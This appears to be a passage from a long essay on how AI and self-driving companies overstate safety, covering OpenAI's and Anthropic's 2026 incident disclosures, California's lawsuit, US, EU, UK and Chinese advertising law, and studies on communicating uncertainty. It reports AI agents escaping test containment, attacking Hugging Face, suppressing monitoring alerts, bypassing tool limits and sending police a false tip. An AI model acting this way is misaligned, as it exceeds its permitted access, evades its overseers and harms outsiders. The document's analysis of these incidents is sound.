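The incident is therefore poor evidence about the risk of using ChatGPT, but much better evidence about the risk that testing poses to outsiders, who never agreed to take part. With the safeguards off, that risk depended almost entirely on keeping the models inside the test environment and noticing quickly if they got out. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public on both points, describing robust monitoring and secure test environments.

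In a later technical report, OpenAI set out what its staff had seen and when:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the cyberattack test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and shut it down |
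| 7 July | The tests resume after fixes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

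Once OpenAI's staff understood what had happened, the company disclosed it quickly and fairly frankly. It published its first account two days after noticing the suspicious activity, brought in outside investigators, and later conceded that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

Its record before 19 July is much worse. Staff had seen unauthorised internet access nearly eight weeks earlier. After the 5 July discovery, they blocked the route the agents had used and restarted the tests within two days. The fix showed at most that the old route was closed, just as retesting a patched chatbot on the same prompts shows at most that it now handles those prompts.

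OpenAI adds that, in early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise what the agents' communications with one another meant. If a spokesperson had described the company's containment as secure on 6 July, she might have believed it, even though engineers in the same company knew that agents had taken over an internal system. The statement would still have been overclaiming, because the company had evidence against it. A company that wants its safety claims to stay accurate therefore needs a way for alerts to reach the people who write those claims.

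California says OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, while OpenAI says its own security team noticed the activity and then contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI's version would be only slightly better for its claims about monitoring. Even in that version, OpenAI noticed the activity six days after the break-in had ended, and Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own systems.

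OpenAI's early statements also show how a carefully worded sentence can be too reassuring. On 28 July it announced that its review had not identified any other activity at the same level of severity or scale. In September it disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026), and by November California put the number of losses of control at over 80. The July statement may still be accurate, since it covered only what the review had found so far and excluded anything less severe. But many readers would have concluded that there was little else to find.

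### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state calls OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. Other states have brought separate suits over ChatGPT and children.

OpenAI attracted attention by admitting to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The number is alarming, but the rate cannot be calculated without the number of test runs. It would be about one in 1,250 if there were 100,000 runs, and about one in 1.25 million if there were 100 million. The count also does not distinguish minor incidents from severe ones. One could be an agent that opened a forbidden web page, and another was presumably the attack on Hugging Face.

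A low rate would not justify an assurance of strict control, though. A company that runs enough tests will produce incidents even at a rate of one in a million, and a low average is of little help to an outsider whose servers are attacked. The rate would be more useful for comparing OpenAI with other developers, if they all counted the same things.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that California seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found. The article also quotes the company's list of steps taken since July, including publishing its technical report, commissioning an independent one, notifying the affected organisations and strengthening its safeguards.

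The point about other laboratories is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it doesn't rebut the charge of deception. If every major developer has trouble controlling its agents, a developer that promised strict control promised something nobody in the industry could deliver.

The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Both sides could be describing the same conduct, because a company can publish a long report on a well-known incident and still withhold a list of known incidents from investigators. The list would be more useful for estimating residual risk, because the report covers only one case and the developer chose how to describe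 it.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant found responsible. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. Court-ordered changes could matter much more, and counting violations differently could make the penalty much larger. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

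### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's first disclosures followed OpenAI's. After the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents. On 30 July it announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet.

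That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, Anthropic realised that the search had missed some transcripts, and those contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

The choice of exposure can greatly change a rate, as the two searches show. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, though Anthropic did not advertise either rate. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but most of those transcripts probably came from situations where the model had no opportunity to attack anything. The smaller search is closer to the right exposure because it covered cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought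 the model could have reached the internet.

Anthropic also published an unfavourable result. In the original incidents, the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation, which partly excuses their behaviour. Researchers then edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and the company's Mythos 5 model still attacked them, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic released the transcript for others to study. It judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but it is the company's own assessment.

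At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described new protections, including software that detects a model trying to escape a test environment, blocks the attempt and alerts a person. The company reported that it had found no case of a model breaking out of a test environment that used Anthropic's own containment tools. It limited the claim to those tools because the four incidents had happened in tests that an outside partner built.

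The next report concerned behaviour that those protections might not have caught. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and described the real-world impact as minimal.

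One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. This site was one of those pages, and the model filled in the form as if it might have information about a case. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The task had sent the model to the page, so the model wasn't escaping from anything, and the design of the task was as much to blame as the model.

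"Minimal impact" accurately describes the outcome here, but not the risk. The harm was small because the police website had a good spam filter, which Anthropic had no part in. A more convincing message could have wasted days of detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. When a developer reports a near miss, readers need to know what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again.

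CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police hadn't known about it until then. They complained that the company didn't inform them for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* reports that they called the behaviour "unacceptable". Police officials later met Anthropic's representatives (*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, 2026).

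The criticism of the delay is fair, but Anthropic may have either found the tip only in early October, because its monitoring was slow, or found it in July and waited to disclose it. Waiting would be worse for trust, but slow monitoring may be worse for safety, because a company can't stop behaviour it hasn't noticed. Incident reports should give the date of discovery as well as the date of the event, as OpenAI's technical report does.

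Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot check whether "minimal" is accurate for most of the incidents. They could check the Philadelphia case only because the police published their own account.

### What candour costs

These three cases can't show that disclosing an incident helps a company survive it. Cruise concealed part of its crash and no longer exists as a robotaxi company, while OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents and still operate. But the incidents were very different, as one involved a badly injured woman, another a company's servers and the third a message in a spam folder. Cruise also needed a permit that a regulator could suspend, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic didn't need one to run their tests. And because all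 three incidents became public, the sample includes no company that successfully hid one.

Speed doesn't rank the companies reliably either:

| | Harm or near miss | First word to those affected or a regulator | Company's public account | Days from event to public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 2 October 2023 | 3 October, mostly without mentioning the dragging | 24 October | 22 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July | 8 |
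| Anthropic, false tip | 18 July 2026 | 7 October | 9 October | 83 |

Cruise contacted officials the soonest and Anthropic took by far the longest, but Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they gave an account that omitted it.

Companies that are candid about incidents do get sued. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that on 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to block AI development by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The first page of argument in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the Hugging Face attack and the false tip in Philadelphia. California likewise used OpenAI's publications against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring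 alerts.

But silence would not have kept a company out of the advocacy groups' lawsuit. The four further incidents that open the complaint all involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, yet the groups also sued Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. Disclosure did give the groups better evidence against OpenAI and Anthropic.

The groups also quote executives' warnings about the future of AI, including an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They cite a statement in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They then argue that the companies are right about the danger and must stop. A lawyer who reads this may advise executives to say less about risk. That would be a loss, although these warnings differ from incident reports. A customer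 can learn almost nothing about the residual risk of a particular product from an estimate about the future of a whole technology.

Cruise also benefited from its candour, even though it came late. In explaining why they had agreed to defer the prosecution, prosecutors gave the company credit for investigating itself thoroughly, publishing the findings and sharing information they could not otherwise have obtained.

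A simple calculation shows when a purely selfish company would stay silent. Suppose disclosing an incident costs it an amount D in lawsuits, lost customers and bad press. If it stays silent and the incident comes out anyway, it pays D plus an extra amount C for the concealment. If the chance of discovery is q, silence costs q × (D + C) on average, which is less than D whenever

q < D / (D + C)

If concealment doubles the damage, so that C equals D, silence has the lower expected damage whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. If that chance is only 5%, disclosure has the lower expected damage only when C is more than 19 times D.

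Cruise had almost no chance of hiding the dragging. The victim survived, the police and fire departments had attended the scene, and more than 100 employees knew, so leaving it out was a mistake even for a company considering only its own interests. OpenAI also had little choice about disclosure, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. In Anthropic's case, the police did not know that an AI model had sent the false tip and would probably never have found out. Anthropic's report is therefore the best evidence among the three of a company disclosing something it could have hidden, though its incident was also the least damaging to admit.

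Penalties after discovery work worst for incidents that outsiders can't detect, which is a good argument for requiring reports by law, as California's frontier AI statute does for some incidents. The calculation of whether to disclose also leaves out the benefit to others. Anthropic looked for its own incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one, and found that a model had broken into a real system about seven months earlier without anyone at the company noticing. OpenAI gained nothing from helping to bring that break-in to light.

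## What the law counts as overclaiming

Prosecutors could charge Cruise because it gave a federal agency a false record. Most overclaiming happens in advertisements, on websites and in calls with investors, where other laws apply. These laws differ in who has to prove what, so a claim that survives a lawsuit under one can still be illegal under another.

### Deceiving a reasonable consumer

In the United States, the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, while customers who want to sue rely on similar state laws. In the policy statement that still guides its cases, the FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception:

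- The company makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
- It is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The agency doesn't have to prove intent or find anyone who was fooled. It judges an advertisement as a whole, including the pictures. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because a reasonable person may read only the headline. A carmaker therefore can't count on its manual to correct a false impression created by its website.

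If a statement has two reasonable meanings, one true and one false, the seller is liable for the false one. This rule matters for the word "safe", which engineers and the public understand differently. A company that means "the remaining risk is tolerable" is liable if ordinary buyers reasonably take it to mean "nothing will go wrong". But the seller isn't liable for every unreasonable interpretation, such as the FTC's example of a buyer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

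If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would interpret it. A promise about a chatbot's safeguards could be acceptable in a brochure for software engineers but deceptive in an advertisement for 14-year-olds.

The FTC presumes that claims about safety are material, so disputes over them are mostly about what the claim meant and whether it was true. Omissions are harder to challenge. Leaving out a fact is deceptive only if, without it, buyers would be misled by the company's statements or their own reasonable expectations. Under the FTC's policy statement, some omissions are lawful even when the missing information would have helped people. A developer that says nothing about how often its chatbot fails may therefore be within the law, as long as nothing else it does creates a false impression.

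### Evidence before the claim

A company also needs substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must already hold when it makes a factual claim. The FTC (1984) explained that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. A company that guesses has therefore broken the law even if its claim turns out to be true. The agency may decide not to pursue such a case, but it won't accept new tests in place of evidence the company should have had when it made the claim.

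The legal standard is close to that of a calibrated claim, since both depend on the evidence available when the company made the claim. If an advertisement says "tests prove", the company must have tests that prove it. If an advertisement doesn't state how much evidence the company has, the amount required depends on factors such as the product, the cost of getting the evidence, what experts in the field consider reasonable, and the consequences if the claim is false. A false claim about a sepsis alarm can kill people, so it should need much better evidence than a claim about a music recommender.

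The FTC sets no general numerical standard, such as a 95% upper confidence bound. This gives the agency flexibility, but a developer whose small test found no failures can't look up whether the test was big enough and has to ask what a competent statistician would say.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered scanners that people walk through at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the FTC accused it of advertising that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

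According to the complaint, an Evolv scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was used to stab a student at a school in October 2022. School officials then increased the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, but told customers that it would still miss some knives, would produce more false alarms and might require extra staff.

Hospitals face the same trade-off when they choose a threshold for a sepsis alarm. Evolv might have found one setting that caught nearly every knife and another that ignored nearly every laptop, but a school has to use one setting at a time. An advertisement that promises both results can mislead even if the company has a good test supporting each one.

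"All weapons" was also a claim that no test could support. Even if Evolv had scanned 1,000 weapons without a miss, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would still be about 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three.

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the main count as alleging false and unsubstantiated claims. A regulator needs evidence about how an AI company's product performs to prove a claim false, but it can show the claim is unsubstantiated by asking for the company's evidence and demonstrating that it is too weak.

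All five commissioners voted for the case, and Evolv settled before trial. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), filed on 5 December, bars Evolv from misrepresenting its detection rates, false alarms or test results, and lets certain schools cancel their contracts. Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but objected to the right to cancel.

### Puffery and investors

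Puffery is vague praise, such as "the best coffee in town", that courts treat as opinion on which no reasonable person would rely. The FTC generally leaves puffery alone too, but it once rejected the defence for a television antenna sold as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase, alongside the seller's other exaggerated claims, would make buyers more likely to believe that the antenna was better than others.

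Companies often raise puffery as a defence when investors sue over statements about self-driving. Under federal securities law, the investors must show that the company misled them about something material, did so knowingly or recklessly, and caused them to lose money as a result. If a judge decides that a statement was puffery, the claim based on it ends before the investors can demand internal documents, so companies raise the defence early.

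Tesla won this way in September 2024, after investors sued over what the company and Elon Musk had said about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense* quotes the ruling, which found that calling the cars "absurdly safe" and Autopilot "superhuman" was too vague to verify. (Electrek attributes the passage to Tesla's lawyers, but it reads as the judge's own reasoning.) The ruling is fair on "absurdly safe", but "superhuman" compares Autopilot with people, which crash data can test.

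The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in December 2025 without relying on puffery. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), three judges noted that Tesla had said its technology needed a fully attentive driver. They concluded that Musk had claimed only that a driver was safer with the technology than without it, and that the investors hadn't shown this was false. They also found no strong sign of intent or recklessness, partly because Tesla had warned that development might be slow. The decision isn't binding precedent. Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reports that the panel refused to rehear the case. A newer investor suit is under way in Texas, where Tesla asked for dismissal in April 2026, according to Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al* (2025).

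Cruise did worse. In March 2025 a Michigan judge let part of a suit by General Motors investors go ahead, in the ruling published as FindLaw's *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*. The judge treated four kinds of statement differently:

| Statement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Fully driverless" | Mostly dismissed | Investors would have understood it to mean that nobody sat at the wheel, which was true |
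| "Level 4" | Continued against Cruise and two executives | Remote staff allegedly took over 2–4% of the time, and cars got stranded in traffic |
| "Safer than a human driver" | Dismissed | The investors gave no figures for human drivers |
| The car stopped on impact (said after the October 2023 crash) | Continued against Cruise and its chief executive | Cruise allegedly already knew about the dragging |

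Level 4 is an engineering grade. A car that meets it must do all the driving within the conditions it was designed for and bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong.

This ruling gives companies a reason to define their terms, whether or not those terms are technical. The judge looked at how the companies had used "fully driverless" and found that they had repeatedly explained it and had disclosed their remote staff. Another plain-English phrase, that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop", counted as potentially false, although the claim failed because the investors couldn't show that the executive who said it knew otherwise. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) concludes from the ruling that technical terms are riskier for companies than plain English, which courts may dismiss as puffery, but the judge didn't call "fully driverless"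 puffery.

The ruling decided only that the allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the judge dropped the remaining claims against General Motors and its executives because others had made the statements at issue. The investors then asked to sue as a class, a request that Law360's case record, *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* (2023), lists under 1 June 2026.

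### Medical devices and high-risk AI in the EU

Some laws cover particular technologies and are less open to dispute. Article 7 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, bans any text, name, trademark or picture that may mislead users or patients about a device's purpose, safety or performance. A manufacturer can break it by claiming abilities the device lacks, suggesting uses it hasn't been assessed for, or failing to tell people about a likely risk of using the device as intended.

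The rule on likely risks goes further than American law on omissions, because a manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that it made no claim about the subject. If the maker of a skin-cancer app knew that the app missed more melanomas on dark skin, it would have to disclose this. A separate provision requires manufacturers to tell users about residual risks.

The regulation covers software only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A chatbot company can try to avoid the regulation by stating that its product isn't for diagnosis. But regulators also look at promotional material when they decide what a product is for, so an advertisement about catching illness early could bring the chatbot under the regulation despite the disclaimer.

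The EU AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and how they measured it, the circumstances that could reduce it, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. These duties, like the Act's rules on residual risk, start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

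The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system. A hospital would learn how often its sepsis alarm misses cases, but the Act doesn't require the provider to tell the patient. Most people who chat with an AI get much less information. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI, but this disclosure doesn't have to include how often the AI is wrong.

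### Self-driving claims in Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences. Ministers can reserve words and symbols for vehicles authorised as self-driving, and a business that uses them for any other vehicle commits the first offence. The second is promoting an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. In June 2025 the government consulted on which terms to reserve and said it expected to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

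The two offences complement each other. A ban on listed words is easy to enforce, but a company can get around it with a new word or a photograph. In the AAA experiment, the materials that led drivers to overestimate the car included a suggestive photograph as well as a name. The offence of causing confusion could cover such a photograph, but it is harder to prove because a court has to decide what people would have thought.

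On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, China, killing three students. The car had been travelling at 116 kilometres an hour with its driver assistance switched on. Xiaomi said the system warned of an obstacle, the driver took control, and the car hit a concrete barrier a few seconds later. After the crash, China's industry ministry told carmakers at a meeting on 16 April to explain the limits of their systems and stop exaggerating. Reuters, citing a transcript of the meeting, reported that carmakers could no longer use "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" to advertise driver assistance.

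The ministry could act within weeks because it didn't have to prove that an advertisement had misled anybody. For the same reason, its action isn't evidence that marketing contributed to the crash. Even an attentive driver might have had too little warning to avoid the barrier.

### Catastrophic risk in California

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. It forbids them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework. This rule covers a developer's failure to follow a safety process it promised, which general consumer law covers only if the promise matters to buyers.

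The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that gave 60 people dangerous advice in 60 separate conversations would probably fall outside the definition.

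The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone isn't enough. If an OpenAI spokesperson had sincerely called the company's containment secure in early July 2026, a court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable for the company to say so without asking its engineers. The exemption makes sense for forecasts about new technology, where honest experts disagree, but it would be too generous if it protected companies whose communications staff aren't told about problems.

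Only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to the larger developers. So far, no court appears to have imposed this penalty for a misleading statement. California's suit against OpenAI seeks penalties under the state's older unfair competition law, which are much smaller per violation.

### "Our system is safer than a human"

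The same seven words can be lawful or unlawful depending on the evidence behind them. The second and third companies here are invented.

Waymo has driven 271 million driverless miles with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable streets. A robotaxi company with that record clearly has a reasonable basis for a claim about injuries. But if it simply calls its cars "safer", some readers will reasonably take that to mean "less likely to kill me", and 271 million miles are too few to show that. Others may assume that the claim applies on motorways, or compared with a sober and careful driver. The claim would probably survive a legal challenge, but adding the type of crash and the place would make it much easier to defend.

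Suppose a start-up has driven 500,000 miles without an injury crash. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and a fleet as dangerous as they are would have no injury crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. The upper confidence bound on the start-up's rate is 6 per million miles, well above the human rate. The start-up would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash before it could claim even that its fleet was probably no more dangerous than human drivers.

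The FTC would have a good case because advertisers must have substantiation for their claims, and the start-up lacks it. Investors probably wouldn't have a good case, because they would need evidence that the system is less safe than human drivers. The investors who sued Cruise failed because they couldn't show that humans were safer. Nobody could show that here either, since the start-up's clean record is consistent with a system that is better or worse than human drivers.

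The third company sells driver assistance. Its customers crash half as often per mile with the system on as the average driver does on all roads. They mostly use it on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway, and they take over when it makes a mistake. This is evidence about the driver and the system together on easy roads, and at best it supports the narrow meaning the appeals court gave Musk's statements. A car buyer could reasonably take the claim to mean that the system drives better than she does, and the FTC holds the seller responsible for that meaning. In Britain, making the claim could also become a crime once the offence is in force, if it leads people to think the car can drive itself.

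Adding "we believe" would help mainly with investors. Pao and colleagues describe a 2025 ruling for the software company GitLab in which such phrases helped get a suit dismissed. The FTC will still act against an opinion if consumers reasonably take it as a statement of fact. SB 53 wouldn't apply to any of the three companies, because ordinary car crashes don't meet its definition of catastrophe.

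British law removes some of the ambiguity about which human drivers a company is comparing its vehicles with. Ministers must write the safety principles for self-driving vehicles so that the vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than the average driver, but nobody has good crash figures for careful and competent drivers, so a company would struggle to prove it had met the standard.

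### Does liability make companies say less?

One objection to these rules is that they penalize companies for being specific. A company that publishes a failure rate gives lawyers a number to attack, while one that calls its cars "absurdly safe" may be protected because the phrase means so little. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, expect AI companies to move towards broader and less precise descriptions. They haven't measured this shift, but the incentive exists. In the Cruise case, "Level 4" caused trouble because it had a checkable definition.

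Lawmakers can respond by making disclosure compulsory, so that silence is no longer the safe choice. NHTSA requires driverless car companies to report their crashes, which is why outsiders can check Waymo's comparison. After its 2023 crash, Cruise could have said nothing to journalists, but it couldn't lawfully omit the dragging from its report to the agency. SB 53 requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, and requires larger developers to publish their safety frameworks.

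Mandatory disclosure works less well when a company can choose what to measure or withhold details. Under the AI Act, a provider will have to state its system's accuracy, but a sepsis model's score depends on which definition of sepsis the provider picks. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details. Rules that require companies to report a number should therefore also require them to disclose how they calculated it, as the Texas settlement with Pieces does.

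## How to state residual risk so that people understand it

A law can make a company publish a failure rate and the method used to calculate it, but customers may still not understand either. To be understood, a developer has to choose which facts to include, how to word them, and what each audience can do without. Researchers have tested some of these choices in experiments, mostly on communication about medicines, vaccines and official statistics.

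### The parts of a calibrated statement

A full statement of residual risk has nine parts, and it is easy to find claims that lack each one:

| Part | What readers need to know | A claim without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What counts as a failure and how serious it is | Pieces advertised its rate of "severe" hallucinations on a private scale |
| Rate and range | How often failures happen, with an interval | OpenAI announced a 65% cut in undesired replies without a starting rate |
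| Exposure | How much use the count covers | California cited over 80 losses of control without the number of test runs |
| Tested conditions | Which version, users and settings the developer tested | A sepsis model's overall score came mostly from patients outside intensive care |
| Comparator | What the alternative is and how it performs | Cruise advertised that humans are terrible drivers, with no figures for its own cars |
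| Known failures | Where the system does worse than average | Evolv allegedly advertised that its scanners detect all weapons, though they missed some knives |
| Outside checks | Who else has examined the evidence | Anthropic called the impact of its incidents minimal without naming most of the organisations affected |
| Advice | What users should do about the risk | Chatbot notes that "AI can make mistakes" don't explain which answers to check |
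| Expiry | What would make the claim out of date | Waymo's pooled mileage includes miles driven before a faulty update |

Probably only a regulator will read all nine. The developer has to leave some out for everyone else, and Grice's maxims (give enough information, have evidence for it, be relevant, be clear) are a useful check on what to omit. Kaas and Habli consider relevance the most important of the four, because an answer that satisfies one listener can be useless to another. In one of their imagined dialogues, a clinician asks which features of a patient the ventilator software relies on. The developer names the main ones, such as the level of sedation, and doesn't list the features the software ignores.

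Their dialogue with a regulator is a better model of candour. The regulator asks whether a version trained without patients' ethnicity, gender and age would perform differently. The developer admits that the team hasn't trained one, and adds that there is reason to believe leaving those features out wouldn't reduce the risk of bias. Developers rarely volunteer that they haven't run a test, and a regulator can't easily find out unless they do.

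A good test of a discussion about residual risk is whether the listener can afterwards make a reasonable guess at how often the system fails. This is a better test than how persuasive the discussion was, and a developer can run it on a few dozen customers before publishing anything.

### Numerical ranges and vague words

Many experts avoid mentioning uncertainty because they expect it to make people trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperatures. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate and read that there was some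 uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the report's writers by 0.28. The range lowered trust in the number by only 0.17 and left trust in the writers almost unchanged, and neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers then pooled the comparable groups from four online experiments:

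| Effect, in standard deviations, compared with giving no uncertainty | Numerical range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A range therefore lowers trust in a figure slightly, and some of that loss is appropriate, since people should rely a little less on a figure they know is uncertain. The vague sentence probably did worse because it gave readers no limit on how wrong the number could be.

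The researchers also found that adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, so "an estimated 0.02%" is no substitute for a range. Halving or doubling the width of the range didn't significantly change how certain the number seemed either. A developer therefore can't expect readers to notice that a range is wide, and should add a plain explanation, such as "we saw only four failures, so this figure could be well off".

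The same team then ran a test on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers of an article on unemployment saw that the rate had risen to 3.9%, and others saw the same figure with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, those who saw the range thought the number less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

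All of this evidence concerns official statistics, and the BBC's readers already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7. A company describing a product it sells starts with less trust. People were more divided about ranges for environmental health risks, where they have more reason to be suspicious. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants across several studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A developer should expect a few readers to treat an honest range as evasive.

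Giving a range can also make people react less negatively if later news is worse. The vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues suggested this, but its two statements differed in more than the range. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns varied only the range. In December 2020, they gave 2,165 British adults estimates of a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness, with or without a confidence interval, followed by disappointing new data. The interval did not significantly reduce belief in the first figures or willingness to have the vaccine, and people who had seen it reacted less negatively to the new data.

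In the experiment, the disappointing result always fell just inside the stated range, so the evidence only supports using ranges that turn out to be wide enough to include the result. A developer that publishes a flattering, narrow range can't count on the same protection.

### Openness about drawbacks

Admitting that a product has a serious drawback is harder than admitting that a figure is uncertain. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of such admissions, in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine. Some descriptions openly stated good features, and some openly stated bad ones, such as being less effective than a flu vaccine. Others used vague, reassuring phrases such as "sufficiently effective".

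Disclosing the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to have it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Stedtnitz and colleagues describe open disclosure as barely more damaging to willingness than vague reassurance.

Developers therefore face a trade-off between use now and trust later. A developer that discloses a real weakness should expect some people to decline the product. But vague reassurance would have lost most of those people too, and phrases like "industry-leading protections" are much closer to the vague vaccine message than to the open one. Only a specific and favourable message is likely to win more users, and it is honest only if the product is good.

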